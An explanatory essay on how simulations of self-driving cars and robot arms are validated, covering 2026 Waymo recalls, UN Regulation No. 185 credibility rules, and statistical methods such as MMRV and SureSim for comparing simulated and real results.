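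In May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When they had passed, the car set off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports, citing the recall filing, that the software did not retain the officer's instruction while it could not see him. A simulation could expose this fault only if something, such as a passing lorry, hid the officer from the car. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Waymo's scenarios included such a case.

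Freeways have caused the company more trouble. It opened them to passengers in November 2025, and one of its engineering directors said at the time that roadworks and police activity can be different there, according to Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. The general danger was therefore no surprise. The filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and later reports give this sequence:

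| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into active roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more do so, after Waymo has tightened its operating limits |
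| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles |

According to the first recall, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks. These two causes require different changes to the tests. If the car did not recognise the cones, the simulated cones may have been too easy to recognise or arranged in too few layouts. If it recognised them but drove through to avoid something else, the simulated scene was adequate and the scoring of the car's options was wrong. The recall's wording leaves it unclear how many cars made each error.

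Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles nonetheless called the cars an "imminent hazard", because workers were present and the cars had entered closed lanes again after corrective action. Seven cars made the same mistake on one day in May, and three did so together in November, which fits the IDA's warning about machines with the same design. Clustering of this kind makes the intervals in the crash table too narrow, because the Poisson calculation assumes that crashes happen independently.

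### Who can check the simulations

Waymo argues for large-scale simulation on the grounds that some events are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. A tornado can't be staged for a test, and a car's first encounter with a wrong-way driver is safer in simulation. Waymo's crash record gives this argument some support, since a company with a useless test programme would be unlikely to achieve it. But Waymo also tests on closed courses and with drivers on board, and the record doesn't show how much simulation contributed.

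The cars' entries into closed lanes suggest a limit to what the billions of simulated miles have covered. Between February and June 2026 the fleet drove about 3.5 million miles a week. At that pace, the eight entries between 1 October and 6 November amount to roughly one every two or three million miles. A billion simulated miles with the same software, in traffic that matched the real roads, should therefore have included several hundred. If Waymo simulated anything like that distance, then the simulated roads had too few such closures, the simulated cars handled them better than the real ones did, or the tests did not count the entries as failures.

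Outsiders cannot tell which, and this is the critics' strongest point. Waymo publishes the reference numbers of its federal crash reports so that other researchers can repeat its crash analysis, and the IIHS did its own study. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) still calls for better federal monitoring, and Waymo was the only company whose mileage the institute could obtain. The simulations have had no comparable outside check. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the power cut that regulators should demand "some sort of proof" that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

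A simulation of an earthquake would be hard to check, because there is no record of a robotaxi fleet driving through one. Predictions about closed lanes are easier to check. When Waymo returned to freeways in June, it could have published how often it expected the updated cars to enter a closed lane per million freeway miles, without revealing any of its software. By November, the freeway mileage and the eight times the cars had entered closed lanes would have shown whether the prediction was accurate.

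## How regulators decide whether to believe a simulation: UN Regulation No. 185

Outsiders cannot rerun Waymo's simulations, but an authority that has to approve a vehicle can require its manufacturer to show how it was tested. UN Regulation No. 185 and its companion, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, set out what the manufacturer of a self-driving vehicle must show, including why its simulator should be believed. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments write common vehicle rules, adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

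Both rules cover systems that do all of the driving while switched on. A separate regulation covers driver assistance, where a person has to keep watching the road.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The rules have four main parts. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and dealing with risks throughout the vehicle's life. Auditors must check this system, according to UN News (2026). The manufacturer must also write a safety case, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting on its vehicles after they go on sale.

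The vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. A note on the draft guidance, listed on the UN vehicle rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, describes this as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Waymo's model of an attentive driver would be one way to do so.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's paragraphs on testing, which require the manufacturer to explain how it found its scenarios. These must include ordinary driving, situations that need prompt action to avoid a crash, and failures such as a broken sensor. The manufacturer must also state how it measures its coverage of the operational design domain and what target it set. The assessor judges whether the virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case, so a gap in one kind of test matters less if another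 kind fills it.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, claims that under the Regulation "miles driven is not evidence". That claim appears in none of the paragraphs it quotes, and under one of them assessors are to count real-world tests along with the rest. High mileage would still be weak evidence without an account of where the vehicle drove.

### The legal position

After the Forum's vote in June, the UN still had to notify the countries that are parties to the governing 1958 agreement before the Regulation could come into force. It did so on 30 July 2026. According to the notice (United Nations, 2026), the Regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months.

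Countries can object until 30 January 2027, and the Regulation would enter into force on the day it is adopted. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the Regulation from that day, would not be bound by it then, even if it takes effect elsewhere. Foretellix says the Regulation takes effect in January 2027, which is a reasonable forecast but depends on the objections.

GTR No. 26 has similar content but belongs to a different agreement, from 1998. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of a GTR into national rules, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. The United States is a party to this agreement, so the vote in June imposed no immediate duty on Waymo. NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until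 the end of July 2027.

Manufacturers and authorities will also rely on a guidance document that explains the rules paragraph by paragraph. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists frameworks for simulation credibility and confirmatory tests among its subjects. The Forum expects to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). If the Regulation takes effect on schedule, the first applicants may have to use a draft for several weeks.

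### Checking a simulator step by step

The credibility requirements grew out of UN guidelines, which negotiators began to turn into legal provisions in July 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024). By then, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, already contained a method for judging a "virtual toolchain", the full set of models and software that produces a simulated result. The criteria are what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, how much skill it takes to use, and whether it suits the assessment. Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research service, has an appendix on how to apply the method.

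Suppose the maker of a delivery van wants to use simulation to show that the van brakes in time when a car cuts in front of it. The maker starts with the simulation's purpose, stating the claim it will support and what would happen if it were wrong. If the simulation is the only evidence that the van avoids collisions, it needs stronger support than if engineers use it only to choose which cut-ins to stage on a track.

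The next consideration is a toolchain's scope and limits. The van's toolchain might be suitable for simulating cars cutting in on dry roads at up to 60 km/h, but not motorcycles or rain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment to the GTR, proposed by negotiators two weeks before the vote, that requires manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. Such a record could have helped ispace when it moved its landing site.

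The manufacturer then has to show that its staff are competent to build and use the toolchain, and to show where the data came from. For the van, this includes recording who measured the tyres and on what surface, and which version of the driving software ran in each test. Tracing the data might have revealed that Schiaparelli's model of its inertial unit had not been validated.

Before comparing the simulator with reality, engineers check that it solves its equations properly. If the simulated van closes on the other car at 10 metres per second and the simulator updates their positions every tenth of a second, the gap changes by a metre between updates, so the simulator could miss the moment when they were closest. Rerunning the cut-in with updates every hundredth of a second shows whether this matters.

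Validation comes next. The team stages, say, 30 cut-ins on a track, simulates the same 30, and compares the smallest gap between the vehicles in each pair. Imagine that the simulated gap is on average 0.2 metres too large, and that the errors vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then in 95 per cent of cases the real gap will be no smaller than

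*g* − (0.2 + 1.645 × 0.5) ≈ *g* − 1.0 metres,

where *g* is the simulated gap.

This turns a general statement about accuracy into something that an assessor can use:

| Simulated gap | Gap to rely on | What the simulation supports |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 metres | 2.0 metres | The van stops with room to spare |
| 1.5 metres | 0.5 metres | The van probably stops in time, but only just |
| 0.8 metres | −0.2 metres | Nothing firm, because the van might hit the car |

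The one-metre allowance is uncertain because it comes from only 30 tests, so a careful team would make it somewhat larger. It also applies only to conditions like those on the track. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a research survey, notes that the UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any extrapolation beyond them. Thirty cut-ins on dry asphalt would justify very few claims about how the van would perform in snow. The manufacturer would need evidence of how the tyres and sensors behave in snow, or would have to leave snow out of its claim.

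### Accurate parts and an inaccurate whole

A manufacturer could validate every model in a toolchain and still get a wrong result from the whole toolchain. For example, suppose the camera and brake models each pass a test that allows an error of three metres. In the simulation, a van detects an obstacle 30 metres away and stops after 25 metres. If the real camera detects the obstacle three metres later and the real brakes need three metres more, the van needs 28 metres to stop but has only 27, so it hits the obstacle.

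*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticizes five existing approaches to credibility, including the EU's, mainly for this sort of problem. It argues that they assess standalone models, and that nobody has settled how to judge the credibility of the whole from the credibility of its parts. The criticism seems a little harsh on the EU's method, which applies to a toolchain, though even a method that covers the whole toolchain can leave an assessor with separate reports on individual models.

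The international standards body ISO has a specification, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, that qualifies a complete virtual test environment by its performance, development and use, rather than qualifying individual models. In the example above, comparing the van's stopping position with a track test would expose the combined error, whichever model caused it. But two errors may cancel on the track and add up elsewhere. If the simulated camera were three metres too good and the simulated brakes three metres too weak, the van would stop in the right place in this test. In a cut-in, where the other car is in plain view and early detection doesn't help, the simulated van would brake too weakly. A manufacturer therefore needs to check both the individual models and the complete environment.

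### Is there a pass mark?

The UN describes the credibility criteria as strict, but strict criteria need not be numerical. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Regulation's co-chair from Japan told the Forum the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise finds no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach. Neither account mentions a required level of accuracy for simulators. Under the EU's method, the manufacturer sets an accuracy threshold as part of its own analysis. Regulation No. 185 similarly lets the manufacturer choose the target for coverage, and the assessor decides whether that target is reasonable.

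There is a good argument for leaving out a common error threshold. A simulation error of half a metre is unimportant if the van stops ten metres before a red light, but could be fatal if it passes a cyclist with 60 centimetres to spare. A single threshold would either reject useful simulations of the red light or accept dangerously inaccurate ones of the cyclist. A figure set in 2026 might also be out of date within a few years.

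The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who register vehicles and license drivers, supports the drafts in its comment to NHTSA because they set performance-based requirements instead of prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026). This is a slightly different argument, because a performance-based rule can contain a number. Such a rule tells manufacturers what to achieve, such as stopping within 40 metres, and leaves the method to them.

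The argument shows that no single distance or percentage suits every use, but regulators could still set a rule for working out the figure. They might, for example, require the simulated safety margin to be larger than the simulator's error in 95 per cent of physical tests that the manufacturer had not used to tune it. For the van, that rule would allow the red-light simulation, with its gap of three metres, and reject the cyclist simulation, with its gap of 0.8 metres, even though both came from the same simulator.

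Without such a rule, a manufacturer could look at its simulation's errors before choosing a threshold that they meet. An alert assessor would object, but another might not, and countries recognise each other's approvals under the 1958 agreement. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* calls the EU's requirements general and qualitative, and says they are better suited to showing compliance than to scientific rigour.

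According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed in April 2026 to remove references to statistical methods for working out a sample size from the guidance on testing a vehicle's fallback response, which is what the vehicle does when it cannot continue normally. The new text encourages manufacturers to justify their choice of scenarios and the total number of tests. The change makes some sense, because a thousand nearly identical tests can satisfy a formula and reveal little. But an assessor still needs to know how often a fault could occur without showing up in the tests, and that depends on how many there are. Even if thirty different scenarios are a random sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet, completing them all without a failure is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

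China's representative told the UN working party that the country's own regulation was based on the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, will therefore be a useful comparison. If its tests work well across many kinds of vehicle, it will be harder to argue that more specific rules are impractical. But a country can set detailed tests for vehicles without setting a threshold for simulators.

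### The assessor's own tests

An authority can check the manufacturer's results by running or requesting confirmatory tests, which may be virtual. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors choose the scenarios based on the vehicle's features, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. The tests can take place inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. Another draft, from GlobalAutoRegs, lets assessors vary scenarios the manufacturer has already tested, such as by changing the starting conditions, as long as the toolchain can handle the change.

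If the manufacturer simulated a cut-in for the van at 50 km/h with a gap of 12 metres, an assessor might ask for it again at 57 km/h with a gap of 9 metres. If the van copes with the first but hits the car in the second, the manufacturer may have chosen scenarios that were too easy.

How much the assessor can learn from a test depends heavily on where it takes place. Rerunning the scenario in the manufacturer's own toolchain shows whether the manufacturer reported its results correctly and whether the software can handle a small change. It can't show whether the simulator matches the world, because a wrong value for tyre grip will affect the assessor's run as much as the manufacturer's. Only a physical test or an independently built and validated simulator can expose such an error. The requirement that virtual tests stay within the toolchain's abilities is sensible, but it also means the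 assessor can't use them to check the conditions where the toolchain is weakest.

The draft said that confirmatory tests verify whether the manufacturer's testing is "trustworthy". The standards organisation SAE suggested changing this to "accurate". Its proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, makes an exception for road tests that cannot be repeated exactly. Accuracy is easier to check than trustworthiness, but it is also narrower, since a manufacturer might report every result accurately and still have tested the wrong things.

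Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety stars, checks predictions more concretely. In its tests of automatic braking, the manufacturer fills in a grid of expected results, with, for example, the car's speed on one axis and how far its path overlaps with the obstacle on the other. Euro NCAP then picks cells at random, runs those tests on a track, and scales the manufacturer's score by how the results compare with the predictions. If a manufacturer predicts 90 per cent of the available points and the car earns 95 per cent of the points predicted for the tested cells, the score falls to 85.5 per cent.

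Choosing the cells at random makes this check much stronger than letting the manufacturer choose them, because the manufacturer has to predict every cell honestly without knowing which ones will be tested. It also allows the chance of missing errors to be calculated. If a quarter of the predictions are wrong, ten random tests have only about a 6 per cent chance of missing them all. If one prediction in 20 is wrong, the chance is about 60 per cent. Ten tests can therefore catch a bad simulator, but passing them all doesn't confirm that a simulator is very good.

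Euro NCAP's method suits a small number of variables, but a self-driving van in traffic has far too many to fit in a grid. An authority could still apply the same principle by asking the manufacturer to predict the results of several hundred track tests, with an expected range for each, and then running 20 of them, chosen at random. Under the draft explanations of Regulation No. 185, assessors choose scenarios by judgment. That is better for investigating a suspected weakness, such as the response to motorcycles, but random selection gives a better estimate of how often the simulator is wrong. There is no obvious reason an assessor couldn't use both.

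### Does approval move the experiment onto the road?

Critics of this approach argue that approval leaves the uncertainty about a vehicle unresolved. They say the authority accepts an argument whose weak points nobody has measured, and the public then becomes part of the experiment that resolves that uncertainty.

The first half of this objection is true of any approval. Kalra and Paddock's calculation shows that no company could demonstrate an acceptable death rate on a test track before launch, whatever the rules required, so some uncertainty has to remain. The objection has to be that the authority accepts too much uncertainty or doesn't know how much it is accepting.

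Regulation No. 185 partly addresses this. Manufacturers have to state the limits of their toolchains and plan for monitoring, and an assessor can reject a safety case whose tests do not reasonably cover foreseeable conditions. But the rules seem to lack an instruction for how the uncertainty in a simulation should affect the decision, a serious gap that the critics are right about. If one manufacturer says its simulated crash rate could be wrong by 20 per cent and another says by a factor of five, the second should presumably start with fewer vehicles or easier roads, or not start at all. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* still lists as open research questions how remaining uncertainty affects acceptance decisions and which physical comparisons are enough to support a claim.

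Monitoring a fleet after launch means learning from public roads. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the manufacturer notices a problem and how many people it can hurt in the meantime. Waiting for crashes would be slow. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on earlier warning signs, using American recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the measure ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time.

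That is promising, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that even a good measure will produce many false alarms. The recordings are also of human drivers. A robotaxi that never follows too closely could score very well on this measure and still drive past a stopped school bus.

The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but calls them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology. The negotiators appear to agree, since they have already planned a second phase of work, with drafts due by January 2029. Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching instructions for assessors, and that some of the instructions don't correspond to any requirement. It has also suggested new rules on what a vehicle must do when it doesn't get the remote help it expects,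 a problem that led Waymo's cars to block streets in San Francisco.

Japan has raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Its paper mentions that it is hard to see why such a system made a decision or to reproduce what it did. These systems also make simulation harder to validate. The Michigan researchers could test Autoware's decisions by giving it the exact positions of other road users, but a fully end-to-end system may have no input for that information. Engineers then have to test it with simulated camera images, and an assessor has to judge whether those images are close enough to real ones to produce the same driving.

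## Testing robot arms in simulators and in learned video models

Single AI models that turn camera images directly into actions are already common on research robot arms. Japan has raised such models as a problem for vehicle approval. A general-purpose robot policy is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and produces the arm's movements. Failure at a task like this is harmless, which gives researchers an advantage over vehicle regulators. The researchers can run the same policy hundreds of times in a simulator and on a real arm, and count how often the results agree.

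Trials on real robots are slow because someone has to watch each attempt and put the objects back afterwards. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of a policy called OpenVLA, or 2.4 minutes per trial. At that rate, a team would need 60 hours to tell a policy that succeeds 65 per cent of the time from one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, because it takes about 750 trials of each for the difference to be two standard errors. That covers a single task, and a general-purpose policy may have hundreds, with different objects, tables, lighting and wording of instructions. The team also has to repeat the work whenever it retrains the policy.

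Simulating an arm is harder in some ways than simulating a van, because an arm has to touch things, which a van should avoid doing. Whether a grasp holds can depend on friction and a few millimetres of position. Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. Appearance matters too, because a policy that works from images may fail when a simulated can is the wrong shade of red, even if the physics is perfect.

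### SIMPLER

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for two common research arms. The researchers wanted the scenes to be just realistic enough that policies that did better in simulation would also do better in reality, and did not try to copy the real laboratory exactly. The policies they tested are now old, but later studies still use their measures.

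To make the simulated arm move like the real one, the researchers replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed the real gripper's path. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed the can when it replayed the commands from a successful real grasp.

To make the simulation look like the real scene, the researchers put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. Doing only part of this could make the results worse. In tests with drawers, a simulation with a photographic background and a realistic drawer but an unmatched arm ranked three policies less accurately than one with no matching at all.

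The physical details mattered less. Li and colleagues varied the mass of a can from 10 to 80 grams and the friction of the gripper by a factor of eight, and the agreement with real results hardly changed. But most of the objects were rigid, so this is weak evidence for robots that handle soft objects such as laundry.

Unlike the CubeSat team, they also made a prediction before running the real test. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base picked up the can in 0 to 29 per cent of trials, depending on the colour of the arm, while RT-1-X varied only between 51 and 65 per cent. The team then covered the real arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29 per cent to zero, and RT-1-X's from 76 to 52. Octo-Base was the more fragile policy, as predicted, in that it stopped working altogether. But the two falls were similar in percentage points, and RT-1-X's fall of 24 points was larger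 than the simulations had suggested.

### The right order and the wrong rates

Li and colleagues used two measures of agreement. The first, Pearson's correlation coefficient, shows how close the results come to a straight line. If *R*ᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*, *S*ᵢ its simulated rate, and *R̄* and *S̄* the averages over all policies, then

*r* = Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √[Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² × Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²].

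It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

The other measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), shows how badly the simulator misorders the policies. If it puts two policies in the wrong order, the size of the violation is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these over all *N* policies:

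MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| × **1**[*i* and *j* are in the wrong order],

where **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Zero is a perfect score. Confusing two policies that are almost equally good costs little, while confusing a good one with a bad one costs a lot.

Neither measure requires the simulated success rates to be right. Here are three imaginary policies in two imaginary simulators:

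| | Real robot | Simulator P | Simulator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Policy B | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Policy C | 40% | 30% | 52% |
| Average error | | 20 points | 9 points |
| Pearson's *r* | | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.13 |

Simulator P has perfect scores on both measures even though it gets every success rate wrong. A developer choosing between the policies should prefer P to Q, because Q wrongly ranks C above B. But a factory that needs a success rate of at least 70 per cent would reject all three policies if it relied on P, even though A meets that requirement.

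SIMPLER had a similar result. When six policies had to open a drawer, the simulator ranked them correctly (MMRV 0, correlation 0.98), but five of the six simulated success rates were 14 to 24 percentage points too low. The sixth policy never succeeded in simulation or in reality. In a task of moving one object near another, Octo-Base succeeded in 35 per cent of real trials but only 4 per cent of simulated ones, so the simulator ranked it just below a barely trained policy that almost always failed.

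A high correlation can also depend on including some very bad policies. On the can task, SIMPLER's correlation for all six policies was 0.98. It falls to about 0.62 when recalculated from the published rates for only the best four, which all succeeded in more than 75 per cent of real trials. Part of the drop may be noise, since each real rate comes from only 75 trials. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson's *r* is unstable when policies perform similarly. Yet developers often need to compare similar policies, because a new version is usually only slightly better or worse than the last.

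Matching ranks are also weak evidence when few policies are compared. *RoboLab* (2026), a more recent physics-based benchmark, ranked four policies in the same order as *RoboArena* (2025), a network of evaluators who compare policies on real robots. A random ordering would match RoboArena's about one time in 24.

### Google's video simulator

Building SIMPLER's scenes took manual work, especially for the cabinet with its moving drawers. A learned world model avoids much of this work. It is a neural network trained on recordings to predict, usually as video, what happens after a given action.

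*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind made such a simulator from Veo 2, a model that generates videos from written descriptions. The team trained Veo further on recordings of robots. The resulting model takes the current view from a robot's four cameras and the arm positions the policy has requested, and generates the next images for all four cameras. The policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. This is closed-loop simulation, but nobody has to specify the objects' shape or friction.

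The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with spelling mistakes or in another language. People marked each generated video as a success or a failure, and the team ran the same combinations on real robots. The team ran more than 1,600 real trials in total, including later tests on altered scenes.

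The video simulator ranked the eight versions accurately. Its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low.

For the altered scenes, the team edited photographs to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then recreated the edited scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would harm performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06. This is encouraging, but with only four pairs of numbers, a correlation at least that far from zero would appear about 14 per cent of the time even if the numbers were unrelated. The videos also suggested why unfamiliar objects caused trouble, as the robot reached for a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

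The simulator also helped find dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. Like adaptive stress testing for cars, this kind of search can find a fault without measuring how common it is. Choromanski and colleagues do not say how often the videos showed unsafe behaviour that the real robot avoided, or how often they failed to show unsafe behaviour that did occur on the real robot.

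The team reports that the simulator models contact poorly, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Its eight-second videos are also too short for many household jobs, and the team considers generating consistent videos of a minute or more an unsolved problem.

### How a video model gets the physics wrong

A physics simulator may have the wrong value for friction, but its equations do not let a cup vanish when the gripper touches it. A video model has no such equations and instead uses patterns from its training videos to generate images that are likely to follow the previous ones. If a cup nearly always rises in those videos after a gripper closes near it, the model may show the cup rising even when the gripper has missed. That image then becomes part of the input for the next one. The policy continues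 as if the arm were holding the cup, and a trial that should have failed ends in success. Waymo's generated driving scenes carry a similar risk.

Experiments support this explanation. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that a standard world model often showed completed tasks after failed grasps. Further training to make its videos follow the robot's actions more closely cut the average error in success rates, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 points. *ProWorld* (2026) compares predicted success rates with those of real robots. A straight line fitted to the results gave a predicted success rate of about 18 per cent for a policy that always failed in reality. Adding recordings of failures to the training data reduced this to about 11 per cent.

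These models made bad policies look better than they were, while Google's made policies look worse. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also found that tasks were easier in both of the world models it tested than in reality, though it had only five real trials for each policy and task. At a true success rate of 60 per cent, five trials have a standard error of 22 percentage points. Since the direction of the error varies between simulators, developers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated success rate.

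Automated scoring adds another source of error. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes videos in which objects disintegrate when the robot touches them. Its automated judge, a general AI model that watches the videos, usually detected these failures. But it sometimes gave high scores to videos where the scene had hardly changed, as if the robot had finished the task.

### What the 2026 studies compared

Several teams outside Google tested world models as evaluators in 2026. Most also presented their own model, so their comparisons with rival models may be biased.

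Results for a model called Ctrl-World depend heavily on the test. *BWM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.986 between success rates in Ctrl-World and in RoboTwin, a physics simulator, for five policies. *ProWorld* compared Ctrl-World with real robots on 12 combinations of policy and task and found a correlation of 0.33, against 0.95 for its own model. The tasks and policies were different, and many of the real tasks took more than half a minute, so the gap between the two figures can't be attributed solely to the move from simulation to real robots. The figures do show that testing a model against a physics simulator is a poor substitute for testing it against real robots.

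*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even higher correlation with real results, 0.983, for six policies that each completed the same 90 sessions. However, the world model in this test received the whole sequence of actions from each session and generated the video that should follow. The policy never responded to the generated images, so the test was not closed-loop. This method also saves no robot time if the actions come from real trials.

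The largest of these studies, by Ma and colleagues, did run the full loop. They took 324,000 short video segments from world models entered in a public competition and joined them in chains of 20 to 30 to make complete trials. People then compared each trial with its real counterpart. The models that worked best for evaluation were those that kept following the policy's commands over a long trial, and they did not always produce the most realistic images. GigaAI, the company behind the study, builds world models and used its own robot policies, but the finding covers many models besides its own.

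A world model can predict the right number of failures and still show the wrong kind. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is meant to put a cloth in a basket. The robot picks up the cloth and drops it, but the world model shows it trying to pick up the basket instead. Both count as failures, but a developer who relied on the video would try to improve the policy's choice of object when the problem is its grip.

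Zhang and colleagues compared seven world models with RoboTwin on 20 tasks, using 5,000 reference trials. They divided failures into bad plans, such as choosing the wrong object, and bad execution, such as dropping the right one. The models' predictions of how often each kind would occur were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the model that best tracked overall success rates was poor at predicting which stage of the task different policies would fail at.

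They also looked for small changes that made a policy start to fail, such as moving the basket. In 95 per cent of these comparisons, the world models understated the change in the success rate. This is a serious weakness for safety testing, which often aims to find the limits of the conditions in which a machine works. The comparisons used a physics simulator as the reference, so they show that the world models fail to reproduce the simulator's limits. The limits for a real arm may differ from both.

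A simulator's agreement with real tests may not last. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that a simulator tuned to familiar policies may misrank a new policy that moves the arm into unfamiliar positions or exploits an error in the model. If imaginary grasps count as successes, developers who pick the highest-scoring policy may pick the one that produces the most of them.

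### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A team can measure a simulator's error for its own policy by running some trials both in simulation and on the robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses these paired trials to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated trials. Its method, SureSim, is based on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique for combining a few reliable measurements with many computer predictions.

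In its simplest form,

estimate = simulated mean + mean paired difference (real minus simulated).

Suppose a simulated arm succeeds in 70 per cent of 1,000 runs. The team also runs 50 paired trials, each done once in the simulator and once on the real arm. The simulated arm succeeds in 34 of these and the real one in 28. The mean paired difference is (28 − 34)/50, or −12 percentage points, so the estimate of the real arm's success rate is 70 − 12 = 58 per cent.

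How precise this is depends on how often the simulator and the robot disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10 of the 50 trials. The simulated arm must then have succeeded alone in eight and the real arm alone in two. Scoring a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of the differences is 10/50 − 0.12², or about 0.186. The variance of the simulated results is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The standard error is therefore

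√(0.186/50 + 0.21/1000) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points.

The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 56 per cent with a standard error of 7.0 points. Without the simulator, the team would need about 63 real trials to reach a standard error of 6.3 points, so using it saves about 13 trials. The table compares this simulator with a more accurate one and with one whose results are unrelated to the robot's.

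| Evidence | Simulated success over 1,000 runs | Successes in 50 pairs (simulated, real) | Disagreements | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials alone | – | –, 28 | – | 56% | 7.0 points |
| Simulator in the example | 70% | 34, 28 | 10 | 58% | 6.3 points |
| More accurate simulator | 58% | 29, 28 | 3 | 56% | 3.8 points |
| Unrelated simulator | 70% | 34, 28 | 24 | 58% | 9.8 points |

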